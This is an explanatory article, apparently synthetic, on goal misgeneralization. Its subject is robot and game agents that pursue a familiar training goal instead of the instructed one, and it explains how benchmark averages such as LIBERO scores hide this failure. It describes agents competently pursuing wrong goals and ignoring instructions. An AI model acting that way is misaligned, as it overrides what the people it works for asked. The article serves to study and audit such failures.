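# Testing Whether Goal-Conditioned Agents Pursue New Goals or Fall Back on Familiar Ones

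## Goal-conditioned agents and two ways they fail on a new goal

A goal-conditioned agent is an artificial agent that receives its goal as an input. For example, a household robot told to put the bowl on the plate moves the bowl, and the same trained network would open a drawer if given a different instruction. Developers build agents this way because one network that accepts many goals is far more useful than a separate network for every task. When the agent receives a goal it never had in training, it might pursue that goal, fumble, or smoothly carry out a task it practiced instead, which can look like competence to a casual observer.

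### Policies that take a goal

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. An ordinary policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in a state s. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also depends on a goal g, an idea that *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) traces to work by Kaelbling in 1993. The goal stays fixed through an episode while the state changes, and success depends on the goal too, so the same final arrangement of the table can be a success under one goal and a failure under another. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a common version pays a reward of 1 for getting close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) writes it as

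r(s, a, g) = 1[d(φ(s), g) ≤ ε],

where φ(s) picks out the part of the state that matters, d measures distance and ε is the tolerance. For the household robot, φ(s) could be the position of the bowl and g a point on the plate.

A goal can be a coordinate, as in that example. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the robot's position for navigation and the object's position for manipulation. A goal can also be a picture of the desired result or a sentence, and *MuST* (2025) describes a robot policy that accepts either. A sentence gives the robot more ways to go wrong than a coordinate does, because the robot has to work out what the words refer to, such as which thing on the table is the bowl.

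Many robots that take instructions in words run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map current camera images and an instruction to motor actions. A typical VLA for manipulation also receives the robot's joint readings, and it outputs a short sequence of future actions at a time. Developers build VLAs by fine-tuning a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web, to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to Google's RT-2.

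The fine-tuning is mostly imitation. People steer a robot through tasks, and each record pairs an observation o and an instruction ℓ with the action a that the person took. *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives the training objective as maximizing the average over the dataset of log π(a | o, ℓ), the log-probability the network assigns to the recorded action. When the observation alone is enough to predict the action, a network that ignores the instruction scores as well on this objective as one that uses it.

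A goal is held out if it was never the target in training. It may be entirely new, or it may combine known parts. For example, a robot may have learned to put the bowl on the plate and the cup in the sink, but never had to put the cup on the plate. The surroundings can be familiar. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) builds its benchmark from the table layouts of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, and tests the robot on other tasks that are feasible in those layouts but that it rarely or never saw during fine-tuning.

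### Losing the skill and keeping the wrong goal

The distinction that matters for held-out goals came from work on agents that had no goal input. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, handling the obstacles competently on the way.

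The reward was correct throughout, and the agent kept its skills after the change, but its goal did not carry over. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. They distinguish it from a failure of *capability generalization*, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. This can also happen in CoinRun. In a talk on the work, Langosco and colleagues presented an example in which they changed the contrast of the images the agent receives, and it could no longer play. Both agents miss the coin, so counting only coins does not distinguish the two failures.

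The coin seems to have had a slight influence on the first agent. An agent that runs to the end of the level will hit some coins by accident, and Langosco and colleagues estimated how many by treating the coin as invisible. Their trained agent misgeneralized less often than that baseline. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found hardly any influence, as their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. "Reach the end of the level" is also only a guess at the agent's goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

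Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise the agent memorizes sequences of moves and fails when something changes. Some other goal must also coincide with the intended one in training but differ from it at test time. Neither condition guarantees the failure. The right kind of variety also does much to prevent it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin.

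On their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal when it earns little reward in the new environment yet still acts as though it were pursuing something, which they make precise by formal inference from its trajectory. Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards, and they added a requirement. Their version has three parts. In the test setting,

- the agent's capabilities include those that the intended goal needs,
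- its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal,
- its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

"Consistent with a goal" means only that the agent performs that task well as it stands. The agent need not represent the goal internally or desire it, and "pursuing" a goal is best read the same way.

The first part is the addition. Without it, an agent that cannot do what someone asks, and does something it can do instead, would count as having the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues call an agent capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well, by prompting or by fine-tuning on a little data, is quick relative to learning the task from scratch. They present this as provisional, and it is the weak point of the definition because someone has to decide how much tuning counts as quick.

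One of their examples shows both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, it followed that partner expertly around the obstacles, collected repeated penalties, and scored far below a policy that moves at random. Competently pursuing the wrong goal can therefore do more harm than getting stuck. A household robot that does so moves things nobody asked it to move, while one that freezes leaves them in place.

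Skill and goal can also vary independently between agents with the same training. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the training levels. Each agent was then offered a yellow gem and a line of another color. The study measured capability by episode length (about 4 steps for a trained agent, 96 for a random one) and preference by how often the agent took each object first. When the line was green, most agents stayed capable, but many went for the line while others went for the gem. A finding about one agent may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

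### Why an explicit goal can go unused

The CoinRun agent received no statement of its goal and learned only from the reward, which fitted "move right" as well as "get the coin". Providing the goal as an input does not necessarily solve this problem. A robot given the word "cup" may still take the bowl, because training teaches a network to use an input only as far as it helps predict the right action, and in a lot of robot data the instruction helps very little.

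Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, state the problem in terms of information. Operators tend to collect demonstrations by repeating one task in one fixed scene, so the scene all but gives the instruction away. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The amount that the instruction and the action reveal about each other, once the image is known, is the conditional mutual information

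I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If every scene goes with a single instruction, that uncertainty is about zero, and the quantity on the left has to be about zero as well. The instruction then adds nothing, and the policy π(a | v, ℓ) can shrink to p(a | v), which depends on the image alone.

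To test how well a policy performs from images alone, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on LIBERO with the instruction masked. In three of the four LIBERO suites, each scene has only one task, and the masked model succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of episodes, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for a model given the instructions. In the fourth suite, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and the masked model succeeded in only 9.8% of episodes, compared with 97.4% for the model given the instructions.

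*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports almost the same drop on LIBERO-Goal, from 95.8% to 9.2%, and explains it with a formula. A policy that gets no goal can only blend the behaviors for all the goals that the scene allows, each weighted by how likely the scene makes it:

p(a | s) = Σ_g p(a | s, g) p(g | s).

If ten goals are equally likely, the policy in effect picks one at random and is right about a tenth of the time. When each scene has only one goal, only that goal's term contributes to the sum. This goal is the *default goal*, the training goal that the agent tends to pursue regardless of what it is told.

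Lian and colleagues' bound describes the training data, so it shows that a network gains little from using the instruction. Whether a network ignores the instruction also depends on its architecture, pretraining and training recipe. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested three VLAs on a LIBERO suite where the scene alone reveals the task, first with the proper instruction and then with a null one. With the null instruction, success fell from 100% to 96.0% for OpenVLA-OFT (a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA), from 91.0% to 31.6% for π0.5, and from 89.2% to 0% for the small SmolVLA.

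A model that needs an instruction may still not follow it, because a familiar sentence might only trigger the familiar movement. A better check is to keep the starting state and give the instruction for a different task, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) did. In scenes where the layout predicts the task, OpenVLA-OFT ignored the new instruction, while π0.5 carried out the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. A model can ignore an instruction even when its internal layers carry information about it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a simple classifier reading each model's late layers identified the category of prompt with over 99% accuracy, even though behavior barely changed with the prompt.

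In a 2023 workshop paper, *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a case between CoinRun and the instructed robot. In their simple environment, an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice among them was often inexplicable. The researchers suggest "implicit goal conditioning" as an explanation, meaning that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, much as a goal input would. On that reading, a robot that ignores its instruction is still goal-conditioned, but its goal is determined by its surroundings, such as the kitchen table. The experiment is small and the explanation tentative, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent has a single default goal that it pursues in every environment.

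### One instruction, three outcomes

Suppose a robot has practiced at a table with a bowl, a cup and a plate, where the instruction was always to put the bowl on the plate. It has also practiced putting the cup in the sink. Now someone at the table tells it to put the cup on the plate.

*Faithful pursuit* is behavior directed at the given goal. For example, the gripper goes to the cup and carries it toward the plate. This still counts if the cup slips and falls halfway.

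If the robot instead picks up the bowl and sets it neatly on the plate, the failure is probably *default-goal collapse*, in which an agent competently pursues a familiar training goal in place of the held-out one. *When Vision Overrides Language* makes the same distinction, labeling runs that follow the instruction "Faithful" and runs that follow the original training task "Biased".

The remaining outcome is *inability*, in which the robot fails because it lacks the perception or skill that the goal requires. In the clearest cases, the gripper closes next to the cup and misses it, or the arm stalls above the table. The dropped cup may be another example. An episode can show both faithful pursuit and inability, because a robot can act toward the goal without being able to achieve it.

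A robot may put the bowl on the plate because it cannot tell a cup from a bowl. On video, this looks identical to default-goal collapse. It would be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, since the robot acts purposefully and fails, but not under Shah and colleagues', because the robot could not have followed the instruction. The stricter definition is more useful for repairing the robot. A robot that cannot recognize cups needs to learn about them, while one that handles cups well but takes the bowl anyway needs training in which the same table comes with different instructions.

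A single episode at the table isn't enough to tell which of these robots it is, even if moving the bowl can't be mistaken for moving the cup in that episode. The practice at the sink helps, because a robot that reliably finds and lifts the cup there can evidently see and grip it. But that practice didn't test whether the robot can set a cup down on a plate without tipping it over.

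## How an average success rate hides pursuit of a familiar goal

Robot developers usually report a single number, the share of test episodes in which the robot carried out its instruction. Running hundreds of episodes reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't help if most episodes call for what the robot would have done anyway. If nine in ten instructions at the table are to put the bowl on the plate, a robot that always does so scores 90% without using the instructions.

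### The arithmetic of the average

Call a test episode *distinguishing* if pursuing the default goal does not satisfy the given goal. For a robot that always puts the bowl on the plate, "put the cup on the plate" makes a distinguishing episode and "put the bowl on the plate" does not. Write α for the share of distinguishing episodes in a test, s_d for the success rate on them, and s_n for the success rate on the others. The average success rate is then

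S = (1 − α)·s_n + α·s_d.

A robot with s_n = 0.97 and s_d = 0.05 is skilled at its default goal and almost never does anything else. If 5% of the episodes are distinguishing, it scores 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 92.4%. If half of them are, it behaves the same way but scores 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 51%.

The 92.4% average alone isn't enough to determine s_d, because a robot that pursues every instructed goal but fails 7.6% of the time gets the same score. Fixing the first robot would also barely change the average, because raising s_d from 5% to 97% adds only 4.6 points when α is 0.05. If α is zero, the average doesn't depend on s_d, so no number of episodes will reveal it.

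The value of α depends on which default goal the tester suspects. Suppose a test alternates between "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl in the sink". Half of the episodes would expose a robot that always puts the bowl on the plate, but none would expose a robot that goes to the right destination and always brings the bowl, even when the instruction names another object.

### Why training tolerates the wrong goal

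The same arithmetic applies to training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses it to prove when a wrong goal can persist. In one example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The true goal R is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal R̃ is to reach the corner. Each maze layout is a *level* θ, and V^R(π; θ) is policy π's expected return in that level under goal R.

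A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal:

argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ).

A maze with the cheese in the corner is such a level, and training there does not discourage the mouse from heading for the corner. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a return under the true goal more than C below the best possible. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are C-distinguishing. The definition requires only one such policy because the mouse may have several equally short routes to the corner, some of which may pass over the cheese.

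Now let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share after deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, some policy meets this standard in training even though it pursues the proxy goal in every level. After deployment, its average return under the true goal is more than βC below the best possible.

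The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy goal and, in each distinguishing level, loses more than C relative to the best policy. By definition, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels. In the distinguishing levels, which make up a share α of the training levels, it earns at least 0 and the best policy earns at most 1, so it loses at most 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. After deployment, distinguishing levels make up a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC. With α = 0.03, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, for example, the average loss is at most 0.03 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment.

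The theorem shows only that training can end with such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by training agents in three maze games on random mixtures of levels, with α ranging from 0.00001 to 0.1. In two of the games, agents pursued the proxy goal until roughly 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so no single percentage is safe for every environment. As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax regret, which concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy.

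The agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested had no goal input, but the reasoning carries over to an instructed robot if the instruction counts as part of the level. It also explains why a standard benchmark can be a poor check. If test episodes follow the same distribution as the training data, distinguishing episodes are as rare in the test as they were in training. Failures too rare to have much effect on a policy's training will then have little effect on its test score. The researchers avoided this problem by testing their agents on a batch drawn only from distinguishing levels.

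### How many tasks share a scene in LIBERO

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 simulated tasks for studying how a robot transfers knowledge from one task to the next. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by remote control, and a task counts as complete when a logical condition such as On(bowl, plate) is true. Evaluations of VLAs generally use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. Three suites each vary one thing (the spatial relations, the objects or the goal), and the fourth, Long, contains longer tasks that mix all three. This design suits research on knowledge transfer, but it makes the suites differ greatly in how much a robot needs its instruction.

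Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, read the number of scenes in each suite from the task files.

| Suite | Scenes for the 10 tasks | What changes from task to task | Does the starting view give away the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | Which of two identical bowls goes on the plate | Yes, each task has its own starting arrangement |
| Object | 10 | Which object goes in the basket | Yes, each target comes with its own set of other objects |
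| Goal | 1 | The goal itself, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove | No |
| Long | 9 | Mostly goals with two parts | Yes, except for two tasks that share a living room |

The task files for Spatial and Goal both show ten tasks in one scene. In Goal, the objects start in the same places for every task. In Spatial, the arrangement changes with the task, so a robot can learn which bowl to take in each arrangement without using the instruction. The number of tasks per starting arrangement therefore matters more than the number per scene.

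This count also gives the best score that an agent without a goal input could get. From any one starting arrangement, it can reliably complete only one task, assuming that completing one doesn't complete another. It could in principle complete all ten tasks in Spatial, all ten in Object, nine in Long and one in Goal, which is 30 of LIBERO's 40 tasks, or 75%. The VLA that Lian and colleagues trained with the instruction masked came close, averaging 71.4% over the four suites.

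α is 25% for a robot with one fixed task for each starting view. Nine of the ten distinguishing tasks are in the Goal suite. Without it, α falls to one task in 30, or about 3%, and the robot could score 97%.

### Removing the instruction

Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* tested three VLAs that had been trained with instructions, and removed the instruction only at test time. The models were the official LIBERO versions of OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and its predecessor π0. The table gives their success rates in percent, first with the instruction and then without it.

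| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 | 97.1 → 69.1 |
| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 85.2 → 15.6 | 94.2 → 18.5 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 92.4 → 71.6 | 96.9 → 51.7 |

The three models' averages are within three points of one another with instructions but about 50 points apart without them, so the usual score does not show how differently the models depend on the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT loses only 0.2 points on Object without instructions, so its 98.4% there is no evidence that it follows them. On Goal, every model drops to about 10% or less, as one would expect from an agent guessing among ten tasks.

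*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* found much the same for OpenVLA-OFT on Goal. With a gibberish or empty instruction, the model completed the intended task in 10 to 13% of episodes, and only when that task was the one it carries out by default. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also found that a blank instruction left OpenVLA-OFT's performance on Object largely unchanged. However, it reports significant degradation only on Long. The lack of significant degradation on Goal conflicts with the collapse found in the other two studies, and is hard to explain because Goal's ten tasks start from the same view.

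Without the instruction, π0 scores only 26.8% on Object, although Lian and colleagues' masked model reached 99.6% there, so the view must contain enough information. π0 probably does poorly because an empty instruction is unfamiliar and disrupts it. Removing the instruction from a trained model therefore measures how much that model depends on having one, while training a model without instructions measures how far a test can be passed without them.

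By that second measure, some benchmarks barely test whether a model follows instructions. Lian and colleagues trained a masked model for 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, compared with 47.8% for a model given the instructions. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* made the same comparison with a small policy on the 50 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0. The policy without instructions did slightly better, at 78.5% compared with 75.8%, and it led by a similar margin when the scenes had randomized appearances.

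A high score on LIBERO-Goal is better evidence, because OpenVLA-OFT could not have risen from 10.0% to 97.9% there without using the instruction. But that score covers only training tasks in a scene where the instruction is the only cue. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* swapped instructions and showed that the same model ignores a new instruction when the layout predicts a different task. The standard LIBERO tests contain no such episodes, so α is zero for that failure and a 97.1% average is compatible with any value of s_d.

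### The same effect in Minecraft

Researchers noticed the influence of shared scenes before VLAs became common. In *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained agents on two Minecraft tasks, collecting logs and hunting sheep. In one version, both tasks took place on grassy plains. In the other, the agent started on snowy plains for sheep hunting. The two plains look different but have similar terrain, so each task should be about equally hard in both versions.

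The agents learned by imitating successful play, and they did significantly better when the landscape revealed the goal. Cai and colleagues explain that the agent then had to learn only one behavior for each landscape. On the shared plains, it had to act differently in similar surroundings depending on its goal. An evaluator could therefore raise an agent's score by giving each task its own landscape, without improving the agent's ability to follow goals.

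They also tested four tasks that all took place in the plains. Without the goal input, average success fell from 55% to 25%, and success on individual tasks ranged from 44% for chopping trees to 11% for hunting pigs. The 55% looks less impressive when an agent that doesn't know its goal scores 25%. An agent in Minecraft can also complete several goals in one episode, so it may achieve the specified one by attempting many. Cai and colleagues therefore report *precision* alongside success. Precision is the number of times the agent achieved the specified goal divided by the total number of goals it completed.

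### Auditing a test suite

An audit can begin before anyone runs the agent, by grouping the test episodes by starting arrangement and counting the tasks in each group. If every group contains one task, an agent can pass the whole test without its goal input. If the groups are larger, the best expected score for an agent without that input is the number of groups divided by the number of tasks, provided the test uses all tasks equally often.

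Counting can miss cues that people don't notice. Lian and colleagues trained a masked model on two varied collections of real robot recordings, and it fitted the recorded actions nearly as well as the full model (a loss of 0.13 compared with 0.08). They suspect that details such as lighting and background revealed the right movements. One way to check for such cues is to train a classifier to name the task from the first image of an episode. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, a classifier attached to the policy without instructions was right 8.6% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, which is about chance, and 99.96% of the time on RoboTwin. On every LIBERO suite, its accuracy was close to the policy's success rate.

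The next step is to measure a *goal-blind baseline*, the score of an agent that gets no goal. Ideally, the evaluator trains this agent without goals, using the same data and architecture as the real agent, because an agent trained with goals may fail from confusion when its goal input is removed, as π0 probably did. Removing the input from the finished agent is still worth doing because it takes little extra work. If that agent scores nearly as well without its goal, as OpenVLA-OFT does on Object, the test is uninformative, and the evaluator doesn't need to train a second agent to show this. Any report should give the baseline next to the main score for each suite, since OpenVLA-OFT's LIBERO average of 69.1% includes suite scores of 98.2% and 10.0%.

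Finally, the evaluator should report s_d separately from s_n, along with α and the number of distinguishing episodes, which may be small. In a test of 500 episodes with α = 0.05, s_d is calculated from only 25. Perfect success may also be impossible. Some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' distinguishing mazes had no solution, so they used the return of agents trained only on distinguishing mazes as an indication of the highest return one could expect.

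A low s_d shows that the agent did not achieve the given goals, but an agent can fail at them without having a default goal. One policy in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* received its instructions but used a weaker image-processing network. It averaged 74.5% on LIBERO, about the most a goal-blind agent could reach, and only 37.0% on the Goal suite. Yet its internal classifier identified the task correctly every time, and the researchers conclude that the policy lacked the fine visual detail needed to carry out the task.

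If the audit finds too few distinguishing episodes, making the test harder in other ways won't necessarily add any. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) tested several policies on altered versions of LIBERO tasks. All of them did well when the objects had unfamiliar attributes or the instruction was reworded, because the movements from training still worked. A distinguishing episode needs a goal that those movements don't achieve, such as putting the cup on the plate at a table where the robot has only ever moved the bowl.

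## Finding out which goal the agent pursues by default

Whether a test episode is distinguishing depends on the agent's default goal, so the tester has to identify that goal before building the test. The scene alone doesn't determine the default, although Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a model's behavior without an instruction roughly as a prior over the actions that the scene makes physically possible, such as grasping the nearest object. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, ran six robot policies from the same 200 starting states without an instruction. One policy most often put the wine bottle on the rack, another put the bowl on top of the cabinet, and three put the bowl on the plate. The first two were versions of the same model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, with different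 fine-tuning. A tester therefore has to measure the default for each agent, and again after retraining it.

### Running the agent without a task

The measurement needs a scene in which several trained goals are possible, such as the kitchen in LIBERO-Goal. It then takes four steps.

1. Fix a set of starting states, let the objects settle, and confirm that no goal is already complete.
2. Run the agent from each state with text that specifies no task. This can be an empty string, a neutral request such as "do something", or nonsense such as "xxx". Keep the states and random seeds the same for each text.
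3. After every step, check all of the scene's goals, and record the first one that the agent completes.
4. If it completes none, record what the gripper touched first and how far the arm moved.

A standard evaluation omits the third step. In LIBERO, each starting state belongs to one task, the *designated task*, and the usual score counts only that task. Suppose K tasks supply equal numbers of starting states, and the agent's choice does not depend on which task supplied the state. If p_k is the share of episodes in which the agent completes task k, and C is the sum of these shares, its score on the designated tasks is

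Σ_k p_k / K = C / K.

A robot that completes one of ten tasks in every episode scores only 10% whether it always does the same task or picks one at random. The usual score therefore does not show which task, if any, is its default.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 by checking every task's goal and ending the episode as soon as any task was complete. The researchers gave each robot an instruction for another of the scene's tasks and degraded the text in stages. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the instructed task in 97% of episodes with the full sentence, 74% with only the content words, and 67% with 30% of the words deleted. With random letters or an empty string, it fell back on a default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove. π0.5 also fell back on one task. Since fragments of an instruction were often enough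 to override the default, text meant to reveal the default should not share words with the training instructions.

### Six policies with no instruction

Jang and colleagues applied the procedure to six checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights). They used 20 starting states from each of LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks and checked all ten goals after every step, for up to 300 steps. One checkpoint was their own fine-tune of GR00T. The other five were public, including Fast-WAM, which is a *world-action model*, a policy that also learns to predict future video.

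| Checkpoint | Designated task, proper instruction | Any task, empty instruction | Designated task, empty instruction | Most frequent tasks, empty instruction (episodes out of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 9.0% | Bowl on plate (119), bowl on stove (28) |
| GR00T N1.7, new fine-tune | 92.5% | 63.0% | 6.5% | Wine bottle on rack (52), stove on (45) |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 5.0% | Bowl on plate (70), bowl on cabinet (14) |
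| GR00T N1.7, official | 96.0% | 43.5% | 3.0% | Bowl on cabinet (45), stove on (15) |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 2.5% | Bowl on plate (53) |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | Stove on (5) |

No checkpoint held still in any of these episodes, which the researchers defined as the arm touching nothing, completing nothing and staying within 5 cm of where it began. Five checkpoints completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes, but the designated task in only 2.5% to 9.0%. The second range is close to a tenth of the first, as the formula predicts if the starting state has little influence on the choice of task.

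SmolVLA's behavior is harder to interpret because it completed almost nothing, yet its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. It also had the lowest success rate with proper instructions, so it may have a default goal that it often lacks the skill to achieve. A tester who recorded only completed tasks would miss this possibility. Recording first contacts also helps with Fast-WAM, which touched the bowl first in 186 episodes but put it on the plate in only 53, so its default object is clearer than its default goal.

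The neutral and nonsense texts gave broadly similar results. Jang and colleagues conclude that the form of the input does not change a checkpoint's most frequent task, but their counts for Evo-1 are a partial exception. Under "do something", it put the bowl on the stove 42 times and on the plate 41 times, although the plate was well ahead under the other two texts. π0.5's most frequent task stayed the same, but its count fell from 119 with an empty string to 99 with "do something" and 70 with "xxx". SmolVLA touched nothing in 153 of its "do something" episodes, though its arm still moved. Testing several texts shows how much an apparent default depends on the wording.

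It is also better to describe a default as a distribution than as a single task. For the two GR00T checkpoints, the researchers repeated the test with different random noise in the policy's actions. Under an empty instruction, two seeds gave the same outcome from the same starting state in only 47% to 65% of cases. The overall rates were much steadier, though the new fine-tune's completion rate still varied by 10.5 points. Reporting that π0.5 puts the bowl on the plate in about 60% of episodes and on the stove in 14% is more useful than naming only the most common outcome.

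The software can also change the instruction without the tester noticing. One widely used implementation of GR00T replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task." by default. The tester should log the exact text that reaches the model.

### Why bad instructions matter in some scenes and not others

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, corrupted instructions in two ways. In the random-noun condition, they replaced object names with nouns from a list that included "volcano" and "umbrella", and kept the rest of the sentence. In the random-sentence condition, they replaced the whole instruction with a template filled with random words, which could produce a sentence like "Please inspect the rusty umbrella carefully." They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, another world-action model. The table shows success rates (%) on the original task with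 the original instruction, random nouns and a random sentence, in that order.

| Suite | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Fast-WAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8 → 99.0 → 66.4 | 97.7 → 96.6 → 53.2 | 98.2 → 73.6 → 37.4 | 98.5 → 90.4 → 75.2 |
| Object | 98.2 → 96.6 → 64.9 | 98.5 → 94.4 → 52.8 | 100.0 → 92.6 → 87.0 | 99.6 → 83.4 → 49.2 |
| Goal | 98.0 → 81.5 → 11.7 | 97.5 → 75.2 → 4.0 | 97.0 → 49.0 → 4.8 | 97.2 → 61.4 → 12.0 |
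| Long | 92.4 → 94.2 → 78.6 | 94.4 → 87.4 → 59.6 | 95.2 → 82.2 → 47.6 | 98.5 → 89.6 → 79.8 |

Given a random sentence as its instruction, Fast-WAM still succeeded in 87.0% of episodes on Object but only 4.8% on Goal. A single habit can produce both scores: the robot does whatever it learned to do in the scene before it. Its score is then C × m, where m is the probability that its default task is also the designated one. A starting view belongs to one task on Object and to ten on Goal, so m is about 1 on Object and 0.1 on Goal, and a perfectly skilled robot (C = 1) would score 100% and 10%. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* found exactly these scores for a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites and given unreadable instructions.

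The match is looser for the other policies. When given a random sentence, π0.5 lost about a third of its successes on Object, even though the view was enough to identify the task. The strange text probably disrupts it, as the empty instruction disrupted π0. Jiang and colleagues also scored only the original task here, so Fast-WAM's 4.8% on Goal does not show which other tasks it completed, if any. Checking all the goals, as Jang and colleagues did, would show this.

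The random-noun results are weak evidence about defaults because the altered instructions still contained many clues to the original goal. Jiang and colleagues replaced only words from a list of 45 object names, which lacks "stove" and "wine". "Turn on the stove" therefore did not change, and "put the wine bottle on the rack" kept the word "wine". Comparing the list with the ten Goal instructions shows that each can still be told apart from the other nine by a surviving noun, verb or phrase such as "on top of". That may be why π0.5 still scored 81.5%. On Object, five of the ten targets, including milk and ketchup, kept their full names. The random sentences removed much more of this information, but some of their templates were not neutral because they were commands, such as moving one thing toward another.

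### Predicting the default from the training data

Counting how often each goal appears in the training data takes less effort than running the robot. The counts estimate p(g | s), the weight of each goal in the mix of behaviors that an agent without a goal learns, and the goal with the largest weight is the predicted default. Imitation learning gives some reason to expect this to work. If every recorded action counts equally in training, the most common behavior dominates what the agent learns. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to open a drawer but struggles with a slider that appears less often in its data.

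In *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed an object on each side of a container and trained policies to move whichever one the instruction named. One task had between 1 and 20 times as many demonstrations as the other. They then gave the rarer task's instruction and measured how often the arm first moved toward the wrong object. These mistakes increased with the imbalance. The preference reversed when they swapped the frequent and rare tasks, so a fixed bias to the left or right is unlikely to explain it. However, they created the imbalance by removing demonstrations of the rare task, so the increase reflects both the other task's dominance and poorer training on the rare one.

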